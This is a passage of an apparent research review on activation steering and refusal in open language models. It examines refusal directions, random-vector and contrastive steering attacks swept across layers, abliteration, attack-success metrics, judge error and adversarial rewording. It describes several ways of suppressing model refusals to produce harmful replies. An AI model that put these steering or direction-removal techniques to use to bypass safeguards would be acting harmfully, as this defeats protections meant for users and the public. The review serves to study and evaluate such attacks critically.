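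They argue that steering left the models' general abilities intact, which would be evidence against mere disturbance as the cause, but their support for this is uneven. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, each Qwen model had the same score, to a tenth of a point, under every vector and strength listed. That is surprising for edits that changed other replies so much, and the steering may not have been active during the test. On MMLU, steering changed Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by as much as 12 points.

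### More than one way to refuse

Both tests of overlap use one refusal direction per model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that one is too few. The researchers computed 11 directions, each from a different group of prompts that a model ought to decline. Some groups contained harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others contained requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the idea that it was a person.

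In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of the 11 directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from separate samples of the same group had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Yet steering along any of the 11 eventually made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, with one producing moral objections and another producing claims of not understanding.

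The researchers describe the 11 directions as a single control knob, but their main results come from steering strengths at which almost every reply was a refusal, so differences between directions would be hard to see. At a lower strength in Gemma, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. With stronger steering, the weaker directions reached similar combinations of correct and false refusals, so the directions may differ mainly in how much effect each unit of steering has.

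Removing directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows how many normally refused requests each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single group | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 groups | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction from one group often left most refusals in place, whereas a direction from a mixture of groups ended most of them. This supports the idea that the groups share a component that any one group captures poorly. But the mixture used its own fixed set of harmless prompts for the subtraction, which may account for some of its advantage. The researchers stated that removing the general safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the direction's low figures in this test, where about 65% of the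 requests concerned unsafe or sensitive content.

The SAE analysis also points to a shared component. The researchers listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each group, and nearly 900 appeared in all 11 lists. However, the lists may be too long to be convincing evidence. They cover a single token position, where few features are active on any one prompt, so many entries may have appeared in every list because they had little connection to refusal.

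The usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones it answered. When the researchers used only harmless requests, comparing those the model refused with those it answered, the new direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The usual direction may therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request as much as the act of refusing. Even if a test finds that an SAE feature is perpendicular to it, the feature could still oppose whatever makes the model decline.

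These experiments also suggest how much a direction's content matters. Removing the mixed direction ended 69.5% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, while random steering in Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 4.6%. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts any reply that isn't a refusal and comes from an edit at every layer, while the second counts only coherent harmful replies and comes from an edit at one layer. Still, the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Content also matters for inducing refusals. Directions built from random SAE features induced refusals weakly and erratically, and in *Genesis Steering* (2026) a random direction scored 0.18 and 0.08, while vectors from refusal data scored above 0.9.

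### Does the kind of vector explain the disagreement?

How researchers chose the directions probably explains much of the difference in overlap. Li and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting average activations, which is also how researchers find the refusal direction, and several of their traits concern how readily a model goes along with a person, so some overlap is expected. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 1,000 of Goodfire's SAE features, most of which presumably have nothing to do with refusal. SAE features can align with refusal when researchers select them for it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, directions rebuilt from refusal-related features had average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original refusal directions.

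The size of the edits may matter as much as their direction. Li and colleagues used each vector at up to 1.5 times its natural length and don't report how that compares with the length of the activations. If their edits were small relative to the activations, only vectors related to refusal would have had much effect. Korznikov and colleagues' edits were large enough to weaken refusal without targeting it. Both explanations of jailbreaking could then be right, for edits of different sizes.

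The two sets of results also conflict less than the measures of overlap suggest. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, at least 75% of the average effect on the ASR remained in every model. Most of the effect therefore came from outside the refusal direction, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues' features. To separate the effect of a vector's type from that of its size, an experimenter would have to apply random vectors, sampled SAE features and contrastive vectors to one model at the same layer and relative strength. Tracking the refusal component through the later layers would then show whether vectors that start perpendicular to the refusal direction end up suppressing refusal.

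## Tests of every layer across many models

Korznikov and colleagues' layer sweep covered only one harmful request and one model. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the first 100 requests in AdvBench and added a random vector at every layer of 12 open models, one layer at a time. The models have 432 layers in total, which makes 43,200 steered replies. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 42% or 92%, depending on how one combines the results from different layers.

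### An equal push at every layer

Gu and colleagues rescale each random vector so that its components have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation it will join. An activation with d components has length

√(d(μ² + σ²))

so the rescaled vector has exactly the same length as the activation. In Raj's terms, the relative strength is 1 at every layer. Late layers therefore can't look robust merely because the push was too small there.

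The rescaling also helped keep the replies readable, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the steered replies had an average perplexity of about 700 with rescaling and over 620,000 without it.

### Three success rates

The layer-wise rate is the share of requests that the push breaks at one particular layer. The best-layer rate is the highest of these. The any-layer rate is the share of requests that break at one or more layers. If A(i, l) is 1 when the attack on request i succeeds at layer l and 0 when it fails, then for N requests

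layer-wise rate at l = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, l)

best-layer rate = the largest layer-wise rate

any-layer rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₗ A(i, l)

Take four requests and three layers:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Layer-wise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | Breaks | Breaks | Holds | Holds | 50% |
| Layer B | Holds | Breaks | Breaks | Holds | 50% |
| Layer C | Holds | Holds | Holds | Breaks | 25% |

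The best-layer rate is 50%, so an attacker who had to choose one layer in advance would break at most half of the requests. The any-layer rate is 100% because every request breaks at one or more layers.

The next table gives the results for eight of the 12 models. As in Das and colleagues' experiment, a success on a base model doesn't mean that the push overcame a refusal.

| Model | Layers | No steering | Best layer | Any layer |
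|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 28 | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 32 | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 7% | 43% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% |

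The best-layer and any-layer success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across the eight models in the main comparison, and Gu and colleagues infer that the best layer accounts for most of the successes. But the correlation shows only that models with a high rate on one measure tend to have a high rate on the other. In the six models in the table that aren't base models, the attack succeeded at the best layer for between 43% and 54% of the requests where it succeeded at one or more layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it failed at the best layer but succeeded at another for at least 50 of the 100 requests.

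### Thirty-two tries per request

The any-layer rate gives the attacker 32 tries at each request to Llama 3.1 8B and 80 tries at each request to Llama 3.3 70B. Repetition can make a weak attack look strong. If the push had an independent 10% chance of success at each of 32 layers, it would succeed at least once

1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 97%

of the time. With 80 layers, a 3% chance at each would be enough for 91%. The rate without steering comes from only one try, so comparing it with the any-layer rate exaggerates what steering achieves.

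In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how often repetition alone produces a harmful reply. They sent 160 requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak and with the model's word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. Many of the requests were fairly innocuous, which inflates both figures, but the comparison still suggests that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from repetition.

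The equivalent control for a layer sweep would be to try 32 random vectors at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that this could also produce a high rate, since the model in their larger test complied with every request under at least one of 1,000 random vectors at layer 16. An any-layer rate near 100% therefore doesn't show that the weakness extends through the whole model.

The difference between the measures is even larger on other sets of requests. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arabic requests from the XSafety safety benchmark. The success rate was 32% without steering, 36% at the best single layer and 97% when success at any layer counted. The rise at the best layer could easily come from picking the highest of 32 noisy results. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the three rates were 46%, 59% and 100%. Gu and colleagues present these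 results as evidence that the attack works across domains and languages, but on the Arabic requests only the any-layer rate supports that.

A similar problem affects a test that combined the random push with GCG suffixes. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GCG alone broke 14% of the requests, and the combination broke 93%. The paper presents this as a sign that the two attacks reinforce each other, but the 93% is an any-layer rate, and the push had already reached 92% without GCG. In four of the six models tested, the combination broke a smaller share of requests than the push alone had in the main experiment. Replies in the combined test were only 20 tokens long, so the two experiments may not be fully comparable.

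### How repeatable are the rates?

The main results use one random seed, the number that determines which random vectors the program generates. The table shows Gu and colleagues' results for two more seeds on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, best layer | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| Instruct, best layer | 42% | 56% | 65% |
| Base, any layer | 98% | 98% | 99% |
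| Instruct, any layer | 92% | 98% | 96% |

With seed 42, which the main results use, the instruction-tuned model looks much more robust than the base model at its best layer. With seed 48, it looks less robust. The averages over the three seeds are 60% for the base model and 54% for the tuned one, a difference too small to interpret given how much the results vary between seeds. The researchers respond by fixing the seed for all later experiments, which makes the results reproducible but not representative. Averaging over many random vectors would be better.

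Choosing the vector deliberately has an even larger effect. A version of the attack that calculates a direction from the model's gradients raised the best-layer rate on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 41% to 82%. The best-layer rate therefore depends on the kind of vector as well as the layer.

The judge model, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors of this size distort comparisons. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

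TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful and FPR is the share of safe replies that it labels harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second system they are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The same thing could happen between layers if steering at different depths garbles the text in different ways.

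False positives matter most for the any-layer rate. If every reply were safe but the judge independently mislabelled 5% of them, 81% of requests would appear to be jailbroken at one or more of 32 layers. A judge probably tends to repeat a mistake on the same request, so the real inflation would be smaller.

The Llama results also show signs of a problem with the set-up. Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 18% of AdvBench requests without any attack. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model refused 92% to 96% of AdvBench requests and gave unsafe replies to only 4% or 5%. Gu and colleagues' unsteered Llama replies also had an average perplexity of 886, compared with 4 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A few extreme replies could have produced that average, or the model may not have received the requests in its usual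 chat format. Either the set-up or the judge could help explain why the best-layer rate of 42% is so far above the 4.6% average that Korznikov and colleagues found for random vectors on this model.

### Do the same requests fail at every layer?

How much an attack's success rate rises when it tries more layers depends on how much the requests differ in how easily they break. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at the average layer. If every request has the same independent 10% chance at each of 32 layers, the attack will succeed on about 97% of them at one or more layers. If 10% of requests break at every layer and the rest never break, the any-layer rate will be only 10%.

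Requests also differ widely in how often repeated text attacks succeed on them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every try fails on a given request falls exponentially with the number of tries. The average across requests can fall much more slowly, because some requests have a very low chance of success on each try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found some requests that broke on nearly every try and many that rarely or never did.

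Gu and colleagues plotted which requests the attack succeeded on at each layer. The successes form vertical stripes because an attack that works on a request at one layer often works on it at many others. They conclude that success depends more on the request than on the layer.

The stripes support that conclusion, but the paper doesn't measure how strong the pattern is. One way to measure it would be to count the layers at which the attack worked for each request. If every request had an independent 20% chance at each of 32 layers, the attack would work at between 2 and 11 layers for nearly all of them. If it instead worked at almost every layer, or at none, for many requests, that would show that requests differ by more than chance.

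Some of the striping would appear even if the push did nothing, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 18 of the requests without steering, and most of those replies would stay harmful at every layer. Results from different layers also aren't independent, because each edit carries forward into later layers. Removing those 18 requests and comparing layers far apart would give a cleaner test.

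The gap between the 42% and 92% rates also means that, for some requests, the attack succeeds at some layers and fails at others. If each request had the same result at every layer, the two rates would be equal.

### Does the weakest layer move after training?

In one set of results, the attack worked best at layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B Base and layer 19 in the Instruct version. In Llama 3.1 8B, it worked best at layer 25 in the base version and layer 17 in the Instruct version. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that training moves the weakest layer.

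They then trained six models to resist the attack, using 60% of the 4,862 cases they had collected in which a push turned a safe reply into a harmful one. For each training case, they disturbed the layer where the attack had worked and trained the model to give its original safe reply anyway. Finally, they blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's general abilities.

| Model | Best layer before | Best layer after | Rate before | Rate after |
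|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 17 | 16 | 33% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 9 | 7 | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 27 | 14 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 14 | 19 | 36% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 23 | 15 | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17 | 14 | 35% | 30% |

Training lowered the best-layer rate in every model. The small improvement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be due to the blending, since the final model took only 10% of its weights from the trained version. The rates also fell at layers across the whole model. The paper describes this as a global benefit from training that targets particular layers, but the training cases came from many layers, so a broad improvement isn't surprising.

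The evidence that the most vulnerable layer moved is much weaker. The paper's main example is Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where that layer went from 14 to 19. But the earlier results had already placed it at 19, so two measurements of the model before this training differed by as much as the reported shift.

The best layer is also hard to locate when several layers have similar rates. Before training, layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the layers on either side apparently all had a rate of 35%. After training, the layers become more alike, so which one has the highest rate depends even more on chance. If all 28 layers of a model were equally vulnerable, the best layer in a second independent test would be different about 96% of the time.

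The test was probably small too. Allowing for rounding, every rate reported after training is a multiple of 1/40, which suggests that the researchers tested 40 requests. With that many requests, a rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The largest shifts, in the two 7B and 8B base models, may still be real, but a convincing test would repeat the sweep with several seeds before and after training.

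Lee and colleagues give stronger evidence that training can change which layers matter. They fine-tuned six models on harmful examples until they stopped refusing, then copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at one layer and let it finish the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying at layer 15 was enough to restore refusal to at least half of its maximum.

They then repeated the harmful training with the first 18 layers frozen, so that it could change only the later ones. The model again almost completely stopped refusing, and the layer at which copying restored refusal moved to 27 or 28. The frozen layers were identical in both models, so copying there could have no effect and the restoring layer had to move past them. It moved about ten layers further than necessary. Copying shows where the original computation is enough to produce a refusal, but a random push may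 work best at a different layer.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction is found. An attacker or auditor who reuses the layer chosen for an earlier version of a model may therefore have the wrong one.

### Eight models and two ways of steering

In *Breaking Bad*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) steered eight open models along directions meant to represent jailbreaking, rather than along random vectors. One of their two methods, Universal Steering, learns its directions from labelled examples and edits every layer. The other, Representation Engineering, finds the main direction of difference between contrasting prompts and edits only the layers that seem most influential.

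The researchers chose the steering strength for each model and method using ten requests, then tested it on 100 others. Grok-4 wrote the requests and sorted the replies into refusals, gibberish, harmless changes of subject and compliance. The table shows the share of replies that complied.

| Model | Universal Steering, all layers | Representation Engineering, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
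| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The larger model was more vulnerable in the Llama and Qwen families, and the smaller one was more vulnerable in the GPT-oss family. In the Phi family, which model was more vulnerable depended on the method. Models within a family also differ in more than size. The two Llama models come from different releases, and the larger one ran in a compressed, 4-bit form.

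Agarwal and colleagues conclude that steering all layers is generally better than steering a subset. It was better in four models and worse in three. Since the two methods also build their directions differently, the comparison can't show whether the number of layers caused the difference. Testing both sets of layers with the same direction would separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of the direction.

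Some of the extreme results may come from the choice of strength. With ten requests and a true compliance rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, so the search could easily settle on a poor strength. The search found no usable strength for GPT-oss 120B, which went from mostly refusing to mostly producing gibberish as the strength rose. That is good evidence that these two methods don't work on this model, but a better direction still might.

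The researchers also interpret the low strengths chosen for the Llama models as a sign that these models need less steering. But the strengths are in raw units, so they can't be compared between models.

### Tipping points

A model can switch suddenly from refusing to complying even if steering changes it gradually. *LSMAS (LLM Security Modeling via Activation Steering)*, by Kuang, Ismail and colleagues, proposes increasing the steering strength in small steps at each layer to look for tipping points, where a slight further increase makes the model bypass its safeguards.

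A tipping point can arise if a model either refuses or complies, depending on which has the higher score. Suppose that before steering, the score for beginning with a refusal is 2 points higher than the score for complying on one request and 6 points higher on another. If each unit of steering at layer A narrows the gap by 2 points, the model complies with the first request once the strength passes 1 and with the second once it passes 3. At a strength of 2, the attack works only on the first request, although it has narrowed both gaps by 4 points.

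If each unit of strength at layer B narrows the gap by 4 points, the requests flip at strengths of 0.5 and 1.5. At a strength of 2, the success rate is 100% at layer B and 50% at layer A. At a strength of 4, it is 100% at both, provided the text is still readable. A sweep at a single strength, such as the one by Gu and colleagues, can therefore show a large difference between layers that would disappear at another strength.

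*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, applies this approach to ordinary behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with no refusal training. They steered the model towards reassuring answers when it chose between options A and B. When they added the steering vector at the first layer, its effect was strong one layer later but had mostly faded by the last layer. Random vectors had almost no effect in the comparison they show.

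One of their tipping points was close to zero strength, which means the model was almost evenly divided before steering, so very weak steering was enough to change its answer. The vector may also have made the model favour the letter A, because the reassuring answer is always option A in the examples they give. Swapping the options in half of the examples would prevent this.

### Newer open models

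The newest models in the sweep by Gu and colleagues date from January 2025. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) removed refusal from five more recent models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, and from their predecessors, then tested them on 972 harmful requests. However, he edited the weights permanently and didn't compare layers.

Methods that erase refusal directions left the newer models refusing anywhere from 1 percentage point less often to 37 points more often than the older ones. A method that optimises changes to the weights without a fixed direction gave a range from 26 points less often to 34 points more often. The newer models were therefore not consistently harder to edit, though Young ran the second method only once per model.

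On the public sets of harmful requests, Gemma 4 was easier to edit than Gemma 2. It appeared to resist the direction-based methods better overall only because of the results on a collection of requests for malicious code.

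## How the wording of a prompt changes the effect of a fixed edit

The vertical stripes in Gu and colleagues' results suggest that, for some requests, the attack succeeds easily at many layers. But those requests differed in subject as well as phrasing, so the stripes don't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers who steer models towards personality traits have examined this effect more closely and find that the same vector, applied at the same layer and strength, can move the model's answers to two similar questions in opposite directions.

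### One vector, opposite effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits and beliefs such as a desire for power. They built a vector for each set by contrastive activation addition, the method Li and colleagues later used for their nine traits, and added it at one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat or Qwen1.5 14B Chat.

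For each question they measured the logit difference

LD = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They repeated this at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector's natural length, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector pushes towards the trait. A negative slope means that it pushes away, and Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable.

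Slopes varied widely within every set. In many of the sets where steering worked poorly on average, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. A vector with no consistent effect would produce a similar share, because its slopes would scatter around zero. In some sets, however, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative, which is stronger evidence of real reversals.

The answer format explains part of this. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference towards the trait and 2 towards the word "Yes". The logit difference then rises by 3 when "Yes" is the target answer and falls by 1 when "No" is. The vector works on average, but half the questions are anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers in their training data, which should have removed any such preference from the vector. Even so, the letter or word that stood for the target answer often accounted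 for much of the variation between questions.

They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as telling the model that humans were watching it. Steering then worked less well on average, but the sets that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The same sets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. These correlations compare whole sets, so they show that the trait matters but not whether the same individual questions resist steering in both models.

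*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) helps explain why some traits steer more reliably than others. Braun studied 36 of these sets on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

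Findings are less consistent on whether the best layer depends on the trait. Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen were best for most sets, including nearly all of the hardest ones. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers vary strongly between concepts, and that using one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when another layer would have worked. The multiple-choice format might explain why Tan and colleagues found such stable best layers. If a model always selects its answer letter at about the same depth, the best layer could depend more on that step than on the trait.

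### Rewordings designed to defeat steering

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, kept the vector and layer fixed and changed a few words or characters in each yes-or-no question. They tested six personas from the same collection of questions on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

Of the four steering methods compared, three add a fixed vector, which comes from the difference between average activations, the main direction in which activations vary (PCA), or the weights of a linear probe. The fourth, ODESteer, calculates a path that depends on the prompt's activations.

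The rewordings came from three existing attacks. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, TextBugger mainly makes small spelling changes, and BERT-Attack uses another language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. Each attack starts with the words that matter most to the steered answer and picks the replacements that most reduce the probability of the target answer. It rejects rewordings that a similarity model scores as too far from the original, and stops once the probability falls below 30%.

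Le and Le measure the effect of the edit as

ΔLD = LD with steering − LD without steering

with the same wording in both terms. They report how often ΔLD is positive, which they call directional robustness, and how often rewording makes it smaller. The table shows both for one persona, a desire for self-improvement, with vectors built from average differences.

| Model | ΔLD positive, original wording | ΔLD positive, reworded | ΔLD smaller after rewording |
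|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 45% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72% | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81% | 33% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 68% | 49% | 62% |

The largest drop that Le and Le highlight is 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, for PCA on Qwen3 14B with this persona. Their appendix includes a slightly larger one, from 93% to 28%. No steering method was consistently robust. (The main and appendix tables disagree for the 30B model, apparently because the main table shows different personas from those in its headings, so the figures here come from the appendix.)

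Le and Le conclude that steering weakens on nearly every input when the prompt is reworded. That describes Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B fairly well, but not all five models. If rewording changed ΔLD at random, ΔLD would shrink on about half of the inputs. On Qwen3 4B, most of the percentages of inputs on which it shrank were close to 50% or lower.

In 24 of the 120 combinations of model, method and persona, ΔLD was positive for 50% of the questions both before and after rewording. Le and Le interpret this as steering that was no better than chance even before the rewording. A vector that simply makes "Yes" more likely would give the same result if "Yes" were the target for half of the questions, as in the example above.

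### Did rewording change the steering or the answer?

After the attacks, the average probability of the target answer was usually close to 25% or lower, partly because a successful search stops just after the probability drops below 30%. A rewording can also change the answer the model would have given without steering, so a low probability doesn't show that steering failed.

When there are only two answers, LD = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of the target answer. Suppose steering raises P from 80% to 88% on the original question. LD rises from 1.39 to 1.99, so ΔLD is about 0.6. On the reworded question, P might be 15% without steering and 25% with it. LD then rises from −1.73 to −1.10, so ΔLD is again about 0.6. The edit is about as effective as before, even though the rewording changed which answer is more likely.

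Something like this probably happened on the 30B model. Before the attacks, steering changed the average probability of the target answer by at most 6 percentage points for any method and persona. On conscientiousness, the probability was about 94% with or without steering and fell to about 14% after the attacks, so the attacks mainly overturned the answer the model already gave without steering.

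The steering may have been weak because Le and Le used a coefficient of 1 for all three kinds of fixed vector. Vectors built from average differences keep their natural length, but Le and Le define the PCA and probe vectors to have a length of 1, which may be tiny compared with the activations. Tan and colleagues had pointed out that unit-length vectors need separate tuning. The differences between methods therefore partly reflect differences in steering strength. ΔLD remains the better measure of whether an edit still works when the prompt is reworded, but its sign means little when the edit barely affects the answer.

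### Why the automatically chosen layer moves

Trying every layer takes time, so some researchers use a score to choose one in advance. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, introduced a score that needs only the activations already collected to build the steering vector:

S = D + C

D, or discriminability, measures how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. It is the variance between the two classes divided by the total variance. If the class averages are at +1 and −1, the variance between classes is 1. With a variance of 1 within each class, D is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If more varied wording raises the variance within each class to 3, D falls to 0.25, even though the averages are unchanged.

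Consistency (C) is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples. If every difference is at 60 degrees to the vector, C is 0.5. Rewording the examples can change these angles and therefore C.

Small changes in the scores can cause a large jump in the chosen layer. Suppose layer 10 scores 1.10 and layer 27 scores 1.05. If rewording the prompt lowers these scores to 0.98 and 1.02, the choice moves 17 layers, although neither score changed by more than 0.12.

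Le and Le reworded the examples used to build the vectors and recalculated the scores. They report that the chosen layer shifted by at most 17 positions, but their detailed results include an average shift of 21 across the three attacks. Many other shifts were under five. Changes in the overall shape of the scores across layers didn't reliably predict how far the chosen layer moved. This would be expected if distant layers often have similar scores.

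Le and Le changed the examples used to choose the layer, and the experimenter makes that choice before the user's prompt arrives. These shifts therefore don't mean that the best layer moves whenever someone rephrases a request. The finding matters more to a researcher who builds a vector from one set of prompts and assumes that another set would lead to the same layer.

They also tested every layer to find the true best one. For vectors built from average differences on Qwen3 14B, the automatically chosen layer was at most four layers from the best one with the original wording and 6 to 17 layers from it after rewording. On the 30B model, it was sometimes more than 20 layers away even with the original wording. Steering hardly changed that model's answers, so many layers may have been almost equally good, and the top one could have come first by chance.

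Rebuilding the PCA and average-difference vectors from reworded examples partly restored steering on reworded questions, mainly in the medium and large models. Choosing a layer by the automatic score often missed the one where these new vectors worked best.

LayerNavigator's score may be only slightly better than random layer choice, even when the prompt is not reworded. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) found, on five models, that steering the one layer LayerNavigator chose raised the average probability of the target answer by 0.02 to 3.3 percentage points more than steering a random layer did. The paper promotes a rival score, but its comparison suggests that LayerNavigator's choice of layer is weak evidence about where a behaviour arises.

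Researchers also disagree about whether class separation is a good guide for choosing a layer. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that separation along the steering direction reliably identifies the best layer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, choosing by separation alone did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models. They also found that the question format splits the example pairs into two groups by answer word. This split can affect the measured separation without providing any information about the trait.

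### From persona questions to jailbreaks

Le and Le's rates don't apply directly to jailbreaks. Their models answered yes or no to questions about personas, while a jailbroken model has to write a coherent, harmful reply. Raj also cautions that control over multiple-choice answers doesn't guarantee the same effect on free-form text.

The rewordings were also close to a worst case, because they came from searches for words that would defeat the steering. Ordinary rephrasing seems to weaken an edit less. In experiments that moved representations between programming prompts, *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that the edits largely still worked when the phrasing differed, though less often. A jailbreaker who controls the prompt would look for wording that helps the edit, so sensitivity to wording could raise the attack's success rate.

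### Push and margin: an illustration

A simple model extends the tipping-point example to prompts on which an edit backfires. It is an illustration and not an established account of refusal. Each prompt has a refusal margin, the gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying, and the edit's push is the amount by which it narrows that gap. The model answers the request when

push > margin

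| Prompt | Margin | Push | Margin after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −1 | Answers |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| C | 2 | −1 | 3 | Refuses more firmly |

Prompt C starts as close to compliance as prompt A, but the edit moves it in the wrong direction, away from compliance, as happens with Tan and colleagues' anti-steerable questions. A stronger edit would eventually make the model comply with B, but would move it further from complying with C.

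Rewording a prompt can change either A's margin or the push from the edit. If a new wording raises the margin from 2 to 4, the attack fails even though the push is still 3. The attack also fails if the margin stays at 2 but the push drops from 3 to 1. An attack success rate counts both cases as the same failure, whereas ΔLD would distinguish them.

Several earlier findings fit the idea of a margin. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features were much less active when a disguised request succeeded, so the disguise may have already reduced the margin. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred more often to requests with a small component along the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found many features that broke only a few requests, possibly because these features have weak effects that are enough only for prompts with the smallest margins.

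*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a similar idea to set the steering strength. At each layer, it compares a prompt's probe score with a target and adds the vector only if the score falls short. Some combinations of layer and prompt needed no steering. The results show that prompts can start at different distances from the same target, although the probe's score isn't a refusal margin.

The layer results require a more complicated version of the model. If an edit gave every prompt the same push at a given layer, the layer with the largest push would break every request that broke at any layer, and the best-layer and any-layer success rates would be equal. In Gu and colleagues' experiment the two rates were far apart, so unless judging errors explain most of that gap, the push must depend on the combination of prompt and layer. The best layer may therefore depend on which prompts are used. Nguyen and colleagues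 describe recent methods that choose a layer separately for each input, which would make sense if this is right.

The margin model fails at high edit strengths. It predicts that once a prompt flips, a stronger push in the same direction will keep it flipped, but strong edits can make the text incoherent, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) chooses the strength that best expresses a trait while keeping a coherence score of at least 75. A margin model of jailbreaks would also need a coherence condition.

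The effect of an edit may not grow steadily with its strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes adding a tiny random vector at each layer and measuring how much the output changes, on the theory that steering will have unpredictable effects at very sensitive layers. At such a layer, the effect of a weak edit could be a poor guide to the effect of a strong one.

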